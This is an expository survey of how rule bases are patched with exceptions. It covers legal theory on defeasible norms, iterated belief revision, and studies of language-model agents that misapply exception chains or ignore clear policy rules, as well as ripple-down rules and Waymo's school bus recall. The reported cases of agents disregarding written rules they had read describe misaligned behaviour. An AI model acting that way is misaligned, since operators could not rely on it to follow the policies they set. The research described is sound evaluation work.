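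In *Sobre derecho y lógica* (2000, a posthumous Spanish translation of a 1996 English essay), Alchourrón accepted that many legal texts, perhaps all, have unstated exceptions. He proposed that a circumstance is an implicit exception if the lawmaker would have made the exception on considering the case. He applied this test to *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, in which a church had hired a British pastor although a statute prohibited bringing in foreigners under contract for labour or service of any kind. The Supreme Court read in an exception. On this test, the Court applied the existing norm if the legislature would have made the same exception, made the norm more precise if the legislature would have had no view, and replaced the norm if the legislature would have refused.

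On this account, the hospital's patch might not change rule 2. If the people who wrote the rule would have exempted ambulance crews, the patch only makes their meaning explicit. *Normas derrotables* (2006) therefore places Alchourrón's idea of defeasibility in pragmatics, which concerns what speakers mean by their words. The test is hard to apply, though, and Alchourrón conceded that a search for the lawmaker's intention may hide the interpreter's own preferences.

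### Why defenders keep the old text

Giovanni Sartor, a legal theorist, replies that legal norms are defaults, which lawmakers write for normal cases, expecting exceptions. He says statutes already mark norms as defaults with an "unless" clause, a separate exception, or a presumption that no exception applies. In each form, someone claiming damages normally has to show only that the other person caused the harm voluntarily, and an appeal to self-defence can then defeat the claim.

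He also argues that defaults keep legal texts stable. People can keep using a shared rule while courts and legislatures limit it, and they can draw provisional conclusions while an inquiry continues. Rules that had to contain all their exceptions would be much longer and harder to apply.

Sartor's example of a court that kept the old text is the case of Olga Monge, an employee whose contract had no fixed term. Under the existing rule, either side could end such a contract for any reason. In 1974 New Hampshire's Supreme Court, which Sartor misidentifies as the US Supreme Court, added that an employer who does so out of malice or retaliation breaches the contract. Sartor thinks the outcome would have been the same if the judges had instead rewritten the old rule with an "unless" clause, provided that the employee still had to prove malice. The hospital's narrowed rule fails a similar condition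 when it requires proof that there is no emergency before the ban applies.

His strongest argument is that narrowing discards the choices behind a body of rules, exceptions and priorities, even though flat rules can produce the same outcomes. For example, European data protection law lets organisations process personal data without consent for several reasons, each protecting a different interest. A flat list of permitted cases would not show which interest outweighed privacy in each case, and a legislature would need that information to reconsider the choice.

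Both sides therefore claim to make change visible. Alchourrón worries that a reader who sees rule 2 unchanged will not realise that it no longer holds in full, while Sartor worries that an editor who sees only the narrowed rule will not be able to tell why the exception is there. Maranhão's reconstruction supports Sartor, because the interpreter's contribution can be seen only in the process of revision and not in the revised norms. A hospital that narrows its rules has to keep a history of the changes, and one that overrides them has to show readers each rule together with its exceptions.

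Sartor also cites experiments in which lawyers and laypeople withdrew a legal conclusion when they learned of an excusing circumstance. The experiments support his claim that people treat norms as defaults, but they do not compare how well people maintain the two kinds of text.

### Different methods for different changes

Maranhão and colleagues take a middle position. They think removing and rewriting norms suits questions of validity, because the list then contains only norms that belong to the system. Defeaters and stronger rules suit questions of efficacy, because they stop a rule from producing effects without removing it. Changes of priority suit principles and values, which conflict but coexist, with different ones prevailing in different circumstances. Sartor partly agrees. He would use flat rules for a close analysis of a small set of norms and abandon a default that no longer describes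 the normal case.

For the hospital, the choice depends on why it wants the exception. If the managers decide that rule 2 should never have covered allergy lists in emergencies, they should narrow it. If they want to lift the ban for two weeks while the secure network is down, they should override it and delete the override afterwards. If doctors have to weigh privacy against a patient's safety, a priority between the two principles fits better than a fixed exception. This advice is based on how well each method matches the legal concepts, not on evidence that one method leads to fewer mistakes.

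### What a maintainer should infer

Before adopting a patch, the staff can apply a few likely future edits to copies of each candidate and rerun their recorded cases. The three edits in the table would together distinguish all five patches, though only the last distinguishes the defeater from rule 3.

An exception works better as a separate rule if it may be temporary or if someone other than the main rule's author controls it. Narrowing the original rule makes more sense when that rule was wrong, or when it has so many exceptions that few requests still fall under it. The list should state each definition once where possible. If a derived rule needs repeating for safety, a link to its source will remind the next editor to update both.

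Real amendment histories could test this advice, since Alchourrón, Sartor and the survey argue mainly from constructed examples and individual cases. A researcher could take statutes or company policies with many dated versions and have separate editors write the same exceptions by deletion, overriding or narrowing, without seeing the later versions. The researcher would then apply the later amendments to each rule base and count the lines that had to change and the decisions that changed by mistake. Lawyers could also read each rule base and answer questions about what it permits, which would test Alchourrón's worry about hidden changes.

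How often each kind of amendment occurs would matter as much as these counts. If legislatures rarely repeal exceptions, being able to restore the old rule easily is of little use. If they often revise definitions, repeated rules and gaps in narrowed conditions will cause more trouble. Past drafting habits could bias a study of these frequencies, because an exception in its own clause is easier to repeal and may therefore be repealed more often. The researcher would need amendment histories from places with different drafting styles.

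## Whether repeated patches stay consistent and are obeyed

Staff can check one patch against their recorded cases in an afternoon. But a rule base in use receives hundreds of patches, and later ones interact with earlier ones in cases nobody anticipated.

Suppose the hospital has adopted its emergency exception and also lets family doctors receive their patients' records. A court then seals one patient's record, so the staff, thinking only of family doctors, add a second exception, "a sealed record must not be sent outside the hospital". Later, an ambulance crew asks for that patient's allergy list in an emergency, and the two exceptions conflict.

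Under the operation that Billington and colleagues defined, each new rule outranks every contrary rule already in the rule base, so the same two patches leave different rules depending on the order of adoption. The agent refuses to send the list if the emergency exception comes first and the sealing rule second, but sends it in the opposite order. Ranking by authority would favour the court order, but a program can rank rules this way only if someone has recorded where each one came from.

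### Postulates for a series of revisions

The basic AGM postulates give little guidance on repeated revision because each one concerns a single revision of a single theory. They do not connect how a hospital revises its rules today with how it should revise the result tomorrow. The supplementary postulates help only when the second change is compatible with the first.

In 1997, the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates. Each compares adopting patch A and then patch B with adopting B alone.

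| Postulate | If | Then, after A and B |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | B implies A | the result is the same as adopting B alone |
| C2 | B contradicts A | the result is the same as adopting B alone |
| C3 | adopting B alone would lead to accepting A | A is still accepted |
| C4 | adopting B alone would not lead to rejecting A | A is still not rejected |

An early version of C2 turned out to be incompatible with AGM if a revision depends only on what the theory contains. Darwiche and Pearl therefore applied their postulates to *epistemic states*, which also record the order in which beliefs would be given up. Two hospitals with identical lists of rules may therefore have to respond differently to the same patch if their priorities differ.

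The main objection is that C2 can discard too much. Suppose patch A requires staff to verify both phone callers and email senders, and patch B later drops the phone check. Because B contradicts A as a whole, C2 requires the same result as if A had never existed, so the email check may disappear too. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez made this point with a circuit containing an adder and a multiplier. If we learn that both work, and then that the adder does not, we have no reason to forget that the multiplier works.

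The postulates are also too weak to settle the case of the sealed record. Methods that satisfy them typically rank possible situations from most to least acceptable, and each patch changes the ranking. *Lexicographic revision* moves every situation that obeys the new patch ahead of every situation that breaks it. *Natural revision* moves only the most acceptable of the obeying situations to the front and leaves the others in order. Set rule 2 aside, assume that the hospital starts with no preferences, and read the patches as "in an emergency, the allergy list goes out" and "a sealed record stays in". When the ambulance crew asks for the sealed list, the two methods give these answers:

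| Method | Emergency patch first | Sealing patch first |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | list stays in | list goes out |
| Natural | list goes out | list stays in |

When the patches conflict, the later one takes precedence under lexicographic revision because it reorders all the situations. Under natural revision, the earlier one takes precedence. If the emergency patch comes first, it moves the situations that break it to the back. The sealing patch then moves the situations that obey both patches to the front, but among the rest, those that break only the sealing patch stay ahead of those that break the emergency patch.

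Lexicographic and natural revision both satisfy all four postulates, but the result of each depends on the order in which patches are applied. If the verification patch is split into a phone rule and an email rule and the phone rule is later dropped, lexicographic revision keeps the email check, while natural revision can lose it.

The hospital cannot determine from these results whether a court order should prevail over an emergency. The staff need a warning that the two patches overlap so that someone can decide. VEPA's conflict check gives that warning whichever patch comes first, provided its vocabulary can express both "emergency" and "sealed".

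### Models reading exceptions to exceptions

Many deployed agents have no conflict check. They read the rules as text, and a patch such as the sealing rule turns a ban with an exception into a ban whose exception has its own exception. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested how well language models apply such chains of exceptions. All three work at Aethis, which develops the formal rule engine they tested alongside the models.

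The researchers wrote 225 cases under four sets of rules. Two sets came from British naturalisation requirements and two were invented, one about certifying spacecraft crews and one modelled on construction insurance. Each model received the full rules and a list of fields giving the facts of a case, and had to say whether the person qualified or the policy covered the claim. For most comparisons, the researchers took the majority answer of three runs. They tested some models in March 2026 and again in April with the same prompt.

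| Rule set | Depth of the chain | Claude Opus 4.6, wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrong | GPT-5.4, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of life in the UK | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| English language | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spacecraft crews, March | 3 | 10.3% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Spacecraft crews, April | 3 | 1.5% | 11.8% | not retested |
| Construction insurance, March | 5 | not tested | not tested | 3.4% |
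| Construction insurance, April | 5 | 0% | 2.7% | 0% |

The spacecraft rules require a pilot's licence and 500 flight hours. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age. Opus 4.6 repeatedly rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, as if the last exemption also depended on age. In March it failed seven spacecraft cases. The researchers ran each one ten times and none of the 70 attempts was correct, so a majority vote would not have caught these mistakes.

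Cheaper models did worse. GPT-5-mini got 25 per cent of the spacecraft cases wrong, and GPT-5-nano got 51 per cent of the English-language cases wrong, although the chain in those cases has only two levels.

The three models in the table made errors only on the deeper sets, but depth alone does not explain the errors. In April, the five-level insurance rules caused fewer errors than the three-level spacecraft rules. The deeper sets were also the invented ones. Simpson and colleagues added some of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed. They have withdrawn a finding that GPT-5.4 did worse with less reasoning because they could not reproduce it.

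An attempt to repair Opus 4.6 by rewording its instructions lowered its overall score, even though the added text correctly described the original error. The new prompt told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 people who did not qualify, and its correct answers fell from 61 to 44 out of 68. This was only one wording, though, and on GPT-5.4 it caused a single error.

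The formal encoding agreed with the expected answers in all 225 cases. However, the benchmark's standard of correctness is the same set of rules that the engine runs, so the result shows that the engine executes its rules reliably, but not whether people translated the law correctly.

A test on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning problems, is more informative. A language model extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules. On the three tasks the researchers chose because they resembled the failures above, this combination got 96 of 99 cases right, against 75 for Sonnet 4.6 and 88 for the newer Opus 4.7 working alone. On six randomly drawn tasks, it got 804 of 850 right, against 796 and 791. The formal engine therefore helped mostly where several conditions had to be combined.

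Simpson and colleagues used the same rules, prompt and model names in March and April, yet Opus 4.6 improved on the spacecraft cases and Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse. An agent that reads its rules as text can begin to apply an old exception differently when nobody has edited anything, so hospital staff would have to rerun their recorded cases regularly as well as after each patch.

### Missing rules and ignored rules

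If a rule exists and the agent ignores it, adding another rule may not help. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, tried to separate failures caused by missing rules from those caused by ignored ones. Their agent, a small open model called Gemma 4 12B, served simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. When a conversation ended with the wrong database entry or without the required information, the same model acted as an editor and had to decide whether the policy or the added rules already contained a sentence that would have prevented the mistake if the agent had followed it.

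| Diagnosis | Share of 715 failures | Permitted edit |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was missing | 43.8% | add a rule |
| The agent read a clear rule and did not follow it | 43.6% | keep the rule and add a more specific one |
| The rule was unclear or wrong | 8.7% | rewrite or delete it (a sentence of the policy itself stays, with a rule added) |
| The agent never opened the document containing the rule | 3.9% | add an instruction to open it |

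These shares come from one small model's judgments of its own behaviour, and the researchers report no human check of them. A model that overlooked a clause while serving a customer might overlook it again during the diagnosis and classify the rule as missing. The 715 also exclude 46 diagnoses returned in an unusable form.

A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the distinction, though not the exact percentages. They tested the added rules alone, then tested an agent trained on the tasks with rewards for correct results but working without the added rules. They grouped the benchmark's tasks by whether the original agent had solved them in all four attempts or in none.

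| Tasks | Success with added rules only | Success with training only |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, never solved before | 44% | 25% |
| Airline, never solved before | 27% | 5% |
| Retail, always solved before | 87% | 95% |
| Airline, always solved before | 93% | 99% |

Rules helped more on tasks the agent had always failed, while training made it more dependable on tasks where it had already succeeded. The first group has only 8 retail and 15 airline tasks. Fourteen of the airline tasks depended on information that the researchers had separated when they split the airline's policy into several documents. For example, the baggage allowance appeared only in the booking document, but agents also needed it to change a reservation.

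The editor repaired that problem by telling the agent to open both documents and copying the allowance formula into the second one. Whoever next changes the allowance must now update both copies, as with the age limit that Brazil's legislature wrote into its code twice.

Of the 220 edits the editor proposed over two rounds, automatic checks blocked 10 and the model's own review blocked 30. In that review, the model looked for another customer with whom following the new rule would break the policy. For 21 of the 30, at least one reviewer found that the rule would forbid something the policy allows. The researchers retested the rest in 60 groups and kept 27 groups. They also gave the editor a memory of rejected edits, because text edits based on one batch of failures tend to swing back and forth.

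Even with these checks, the text of the policy and rules grew by 69 per cent for retail and 83 per cent for the airline in two rounds. Disobedience contributed to this growth, because when an agent ignored a rule, the fix was to add a more specific one beside it. The hospital would do better to find out why its agent ignored the first rule. If the agent knows that sealed records must stay inside and sends one anyway, a program that blocks the transmission is more useful than a second warning. But blocking works only for prohibited acts and cannot make an agent do something required, such as answering an ambulance crew.

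### Regressions in rules kept as text

Systems that store lessons in ordinary language can lose old behaviour as they learn new exceptions. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose notes on each action change after a developer comments on its mistakes. One airline rule allowed a refund to insured customers who cancelled for health or weather reasons. After the developer corrected one case, the system broadened its note. The agent then handled similar cases correctly but also accepted a voluntary cancellation it should have refused. A second correction narrowed the note to unforeseen reasons.

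With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, PolicyBank's notes raised the agent's success on the cases they targeted, airline tasks that exposed a gap in the policy, from 1 to 74 per cent. With clarifications written by people, it reached 90 per cent. The difference was larger when the agent had to succeed in all four attempts, at 48 per cent with the notes and 87 per cent with the human clarifications.

On the original airline tasks, average success rose from 66 to 70 per cent. The notes may still have caused regressions, because newly solved tasks can offset newly broken ones in an average. Choi and colleagues do not report how many earlier successes became failures. They ran the tasks in five different orders but give only averages, so the effect of order is also unknown.

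The target policy was itself doubtful. Choi and colleagues built PolicyBank's tests from cases in which a benchmark's marked answers contradicted its written rules, and they treated the answers as the true requirement. Others had treated these answers as errors and corrected them. The boundary the system eventually learned is also hard to apply, since one case meant to test the broader refund gives "change of plans" as the customer's reason.

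To measure regressions in VEPA's evaluation, Nguyen and colleagues took the cases that every method had decided correctly before adapting and counted how many each method later got wrong. Besides RIPPER, the comparison included Hoeffding Tree, which learns a decision tree from the cases.

| Method | Form of the rules | Correct decisions later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | formal rules, tested on earlier successes | 3.8% |
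| Hoeffding Tree | decision tree, updated each round | 6.6% |
| AGrail | notes in ordinary language | 7.5% |
| LiSA | notes in ordinary language | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | formal rules, relearned each round | 12.7% |

VEPA reversed about half as many correct decisions as the two text systems, LiSA and AGrail. RIPPER, which also produces formal rules, reversed the most, so formal rules alone do not prevent regressions. VEPA compares each proposed patch with earlier successes, while RIPPER relearns its whole rule set from the accumulated cases. LiSA and AGrail might also reverse fewer correct decisions if staff tested every new note on old cases before accepting it.

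Such tests are harder to interpret for text because a model can change its answer even when the rules stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues simply reran tasks that their agent had always solved, its success rate fell from 100 to 92.9 per cent, because it had solved some of them partly by luck. A hospital that saw 7 of 100 old cases fail after a patch might therefore wrongly blame the patch. Zhang and colleagues ran the old and new versions six times each on the same tasks and kept a group of edits only if the new version had at least four more successes in total. Comparing the new version with the original results instead would have reversed 22 of their 60 decisions.

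### Choosing the form of a rule

Formal rules make it practical to check a long history of patches for conflicts. A program can quickly compare all 10,000 pairs formed by 100 rules that allow actions and 100 that refuse them. Checking pairs is enough in VEPA because each of its rules gives a decision directly. If rules pass conclusions to one another, as definitions do, some conflicts may appear only when three or more rules combine, like the one over stored phone messages, and the checker must follow the whole chain.

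No comparable check exists for notes in ordinary language. Another model can look for contradictions among them, but it may miss some and can give different answers when asked twice. But a text rule can mention anything. Even at the end of VEPA's tests, its formal rules left some new cases for a model to judge. If VEPA's fixed vocabulary cannot record that a court has sealed a file, the staff cannot write the second exception as a formal rule, and the checker will find no conflict with the emergency exception.

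Checking for overlap also does not remove the effect of the order in which cases arrive. VEPA's scores varied between shuffled orders of the same kinds of cases, and varied more over 30 rounds than over 10. Some of that variation arises because the model that drafts the patches does not give the same output every time. Still, two hospitals that started with the same rules and saw the same cases in different orders could end up with rule bases that disagree with each other, even if neither contains internal conflicts.

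A hospital can use both formal rules and text instructions if it decides which one controls each action. Bans on releasing records suit formal rules, because a program can enforce them and test them against each other. Instructions about what to ask a caller or how to explain a refusal can stay in text. The sealing rule could begin as a text instruction to pass every request for that patient's record to a person. Once the staff have added "sealed" to the vocabulary, they can write the sealing rule as a formal rule. The checker will then show them the case they had not considered, a sealed allergy list in an emergency.

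## Whether exceptions can be patched quickly enough in deployed systems

A patch doesn't help people whose requests the agent decides before the patch arrives. In the hospital example, five days pass between the wrong refusal and the new exception. If an ambulance crew asks for an allergy list every other day on average, the agent turns away two or three more crews in that time. The number of further mistakes is roughly the rate at which exceptional cases arrive multiplied by the delay, so a five-day delay may be harmless for an agent that meets one such case a year and unacceptable for one that meets a hundred a day.

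### The parts of the delay

Six things have to happen before the mistakes stop:

1. Someone notices that a decision was wrong.
2. Someone works out what made the case exceptional.
3. A person or program drafts a change to the rules.
4. A person or program checks the draft for conflicts and regressions.
5. Someone with authority approves it.
6. The new rules reach the agents already at work.

Logicians and computer scientists have worked mostly on drafting and checking revisions, which programs often do quickly. AutoSpec completed all its rounds in seconds. Norm revision is NP-complete in general, but even a solver that runs for its full 15-minute limit adds little to a delay of several days.

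Noticing the problem took three of the hospital's five days, partly because the agent's refusal broke no rule, so a monitor that checked its actions against its rules would have found nothing wrong. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a rule-based program should recognise when a case is beyond its competence and ask for help. The hospital could approximate this by having the agent report any request with a new combination of facts, such as an emergency and an outside caller.

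Approval is slow when the person who notices a mistake in a rule has no authority to change it. Delivering the revised rule can also take longer than it seems, because an agent that reads its rules at the start of a session may follow the old ones until that session ends.

### Ripple-down rules in pathology laboratories

The longest field record of people adding exceptions to a working system comes from *ripple-down rules*, a method that Paul Compton and other researchers in Sydney developed after struggling to maintain an earlier program that interpreted thyroid tests. According to *Ripple Down Rules*, an annotated list of papers, Compton and Jansen argued in 1990 that experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion. Experts can only justify it, and the justification fits a particular context, so Compton and Jansen concluded that people should add knowledge to a system case by case.

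In the basic version, the program stores each rule with the case that prompted it. When a decision is wrong, the expert attaches a new rule to the rule that made it. The new rule applies only where the old one would have decided the case, so decisions made by other rules stay the same. Later versions allow several conclusions per case and show the expert the stored cases that the new rule would affect. The expert then adds conditions until the rule no longer applies to cases it shouldn't.

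Suppose the hospital's program had stored an advertiser's request for an allergy list with rule 2. A doctor correcting the day-5 refusal first selects "allergy list" as the reason to send the list. The program shows her the advertiser's request, which the new rule would also grant, so she adds "emergency". "Ambulance crew" would have separated the two cases equally well, but she chooses "emergency" because that is why she wants the list sent.

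An exception attached in this way stops applying when rule 2 does, whereas the separate permission in rule 3 would still apply. If another rule also bans sending the list, the doctor has to attach the exception to that rule too. The check also covers only stored cases, so it can miss a regression in a kind of request that never prompted a rule.

The first large system, PEIRS, wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, PEIRS entered routine use with about 200 rules and grew to about 2,000, built by a trainee specialist. It commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day. A pathologist checked the comments, so the laboratory could catch wrong ones early. PEIRS went out of use because a new hospital information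 system could not send it cases.

Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company founded by members of the same group, sells a later version to laboratories. The appendix gives these figures:

| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Rule bases in use | over 800, across more than 90 sites |
| Largest rule base | about 16,000 rules |
| One rule base followed for 8 years | 3,000 rules |
| Time spent adding rules to it | about 28 hours in the first year, about 10 hours or less in each later year |
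| Median time to add a rule | a minute or two |

The figures are consistent, since eight years at those rates come to at most about 98 hours, or roughly two minutes for each of the 3,000 rules. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) also found in the company's logs that experts kept adding rules for years and that neither the size nor the age of a rule base slowed them down.

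The evidence comes from the company that sells the product and from people connected with it. Many of the appendix's figures come from the company's website, and the appendix discloses that Compton owns a small shareholding. It gives no error rate for the rules. It reports that laboratories issue over 80 per cent of patient-specific reports without human validation, which shows that they trust the rules but not how often the comments are wrong. When nobody reads a report before it goes out, a wrong comment may also take longer to notice than it did with PEIRS.

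The minute or two also leaves out the first two parts of the delay. According to the appendix, adding a rule is fast because the pathologist has already seen which feature of the case justifies it. The pathologist can usually approve the rule too, and its conclusion is only a comment. Another company, Erudine, used the method to reproduce the behaviour of old software. Its analysts had to construct much more complicated outcomes, which the appendix suggests may have been a difficulty. The hospital could expect similar speed for a choice between sending and refusing if the doctor at the keyboard has authority to make it.

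It is also unclear how well the method would spread. In all but one of the industrial applications in the appendix, the person who promoted the method already had direct experience of it. Compton and colleagues themselves ask whether experts in other fields would choose to keep adding rules.

### Agent Gym and expert approval

*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to correct an agent built on a language model. An expert explains the problem informally to an engineer, who interprets the explanation, changes the code or instructions, and redeploys the agent for the expert to check. The researchers, who work at Google Cloud, call this process slow and error-prone, and their system tries to remove the engineer from it.

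In Agent Gym, an expert describes a mistake in plain language and a language model drafts a correction rule. A program checks the rule's form, confirms that it matches the reported case and looks for unwanted matches in a sample of other cases. If it finds any, the model narrows the rule. If unwanted matches remain after three attempts, the expert sees them with a warning. No rule takes effect until the expert approves it. The researchers suggest a second approver in some cases.

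The correction rules work on the agent's output without changing the agent, so they don't require redeploying it. If the agent stops too early, as the hospital's agent did on day 5, a rule can have a language model continue from that point and produce a new decision.

Agent Gym therefore shortens the time it takes to describe an exception, draft a revision and deliver it, but it helps less with noticing the exception. A separate program compares each decision with a written book of business rules and reports a violation only if three checks agree. This can catch an agent that misapplies a rule, but the day-5 refusal followed the hospital's rules and would have passed, so an expert would still have to spot it.

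One expert can approve a correction for a narrow group of cases, which is faster than approving a change to the rule book or the agent, since that takes several people. A hospital could likewise let a senior doctor approve the emergency exception but require its managers to approve any change to rule 2 itself.

Omran and colleagues provide a working implementation for processing invoices but report no timings from use. The time saved by removing the engineer is therefore unknown.

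### Waiting for more than one mistake

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, remove the human approver as well. Their agent works under a set of text files and a *guard*, a smaller model that judges whether an action is safe. After each task, a language model reads the record of what happened and may edit the files before the next task begins. The amount of evidence it needs depends on what it wants to change:

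| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Add a short lesson to memory | one task with a verified outcome |
| Add a new procedure | the same failure in at least three tasks |
| Change the policy on how to treat the guard's verdicts | more than one wrong verdict |
| Retrain the guard | 512 tasks, in the experiments |

A single false alarm therefore cannot change the guard policy, although it can add a lesson to memory. The first three limits are instructions to the model, whereas Agent Gym enforces its checks in code. The program that checks each edit looks only at the edit's structure and doesn't replay earlier tasks.

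In a stream of 1,024 benchmark tasks, the system ended 28.4 per cent unsafely when no part of it could be updated. This fell to 18.0 per cent when the text files could be updated, and to 14.0 per cent when Cheng and colleagues also retrained the guard after the first 512 tasks. Task success rose from 43.8 to 76.1 per cent.

On 200 new tasks involving attacks, the edited files cut unsafe outcomes from 20 per cent to zero. On 100 new general safety tasks, however, they raised unsafe outcomes from 17 to 23 per cent and lowered success from 73 to 67 per cent. Retraining the guard on all 1,024 tasks brought unsafe outcomes back to 17 per cent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that quick edits can improve one kind of decision and worsen another.

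The system also received feedback after every benchmark task on whether the outcome was safe. A hospital agent does not get this feedback, so these experiments leave out the time needed to discover an unsafe outcome, which was the part of the delay that hurt the hospital most.

Waiting for more evidence before patching guards against patches based on an unusual case or a wrong label, but it leaves a known exception unhandled. Suppose that one in ten patches drafted from a single case is wrong, and that a wrong patch releases five records before anyone notices. Patching immediately then causes an average of half a wrongful release per patch. Waiting for two more cases means refusing records to two more ambulance crews. Even if waiting catches every bad patch, it is worthwhile only if one wrongful release is more than four times as bad as one refusal.

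Patches that a model has guessed from outcomes should wait for more evidence, as in VEPA's evidence test. With ripple-down rules, an expert can add a patch after a single case because they also supply the reason for it.

### Waymo's school bus correction

The US road safety regulator's file on Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, records a correction to driving software already in use. The fault resembled a missing priority between two rules, but the software is not a formal rule base, so the case does not show how quickly anyone can edit a list of norms.

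Waymo's cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, says that an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. Some cars then classed themselves as being in a bus's way and drove past it. After the correction, the aim of not blocking vehicles no longer took precedence over staying stopped.

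| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known case, found through Waymo's monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the fault and write a correction |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release it outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The update reaches all 3,067 vehicles in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides to conduct a recall |

The last vehicle received the update 56 days after the first known case. The decision to release the correction came 38 days after that case, the first update followed six days later, and the rollout took another 12 days. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault, the last on 14 November, during the rollout, and reported no collisions. Waymo owned every affected car and did not have to wait for other owners, so the rollout took 12 days because Waymo chose to release the update gradually. A gradual release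 limits the damage from a bad patch but leaves the old fault in the remaining cars for longer.

It is still unclear whether the correction held. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 illegal passes in the 2025–26 school year. According to The Robot Report, the district said in a letter that five came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said that every car had the correction. The inquiry will examine their causes and whether the remedy was adequate.

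Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known case did not lead to one. The later incidents may also have other causes. A patch can fix its target fault while the same bad outcome remains possible in another way, so an operator should keep counting bad outcomes after the patch as well as testing for the original fault.

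### Interim measures

Operators can often act before they have a patch. The hospital could suspend rule 2 as soon as someone notices the refusal, but this would open its whole archive to requests. It could instead route emergency requests to staff rather than the agent. Agent Gym lets an expert disable a correction rule without deleting it and backs up the rule base before every change, so a suspension is easy to reverse.

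Operators can also find suspension too costly. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient.

Asking a person avoids some of those drawbacks, but the person may be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the correction. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt in a crash, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

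A hospital that sends emergency requests to a duty doctor should give her the original request and a way to ring the caller back, not just a yes-or-no question. It also has to decide what the agent does while it waits for her answer. A car can usually stay stopped behind a bus without much harm, but a hospital agent that keeps refusing while the doctor fails to answer causes the harm that sending requests to her was meant to prevent.

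A temporary exception is a third option. On day 8, the hospital could allow allergy lists to go out in emergencies for the next 14 days, log every release and have someone review the log daily. The wording may be too broad, but the expiry date limits how long a bad version can last. Agent Gym has no automatic expiry for its rules, so its users would have to remember to switch off a temporary one. Expiry is also risky because the old ban returns on day 22 if the managers have not adopted a permanent patch.

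### Which tasks can wait

The measured delays are acceptable when someone can hold or reverse a decision before it does harm. A pathologist who reads a comment before it leaves the laboratory can correct both the comment and the rule in minutes. Taking several days to correct an invoice agent's mistake may also be acceptable if nobody pays the invoice in the meantime, though Agent Gym's developers have not measured how long their process takes.

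Mistakes in driving past school buses need much faster correction, because each one can injure a child immediately. A correction that takes 56 days is too slow unless an interim measure works from the first days. Drafting the change faster would have saved only part of that time, since Waymo also had to notice the pattern, test the change and deliver it.

The ambulance crew's request needs an answer within minutes. Even if the hospital cut its total delay to the two minutes a pathologist needs to add a rule, the old ban would still block the first crew's request, and the patch would help only later crews. To help the first crew, the hospital needs an instruction in place before day 1 that sends any refused emergency request to someone on duty who has authority to release the record.
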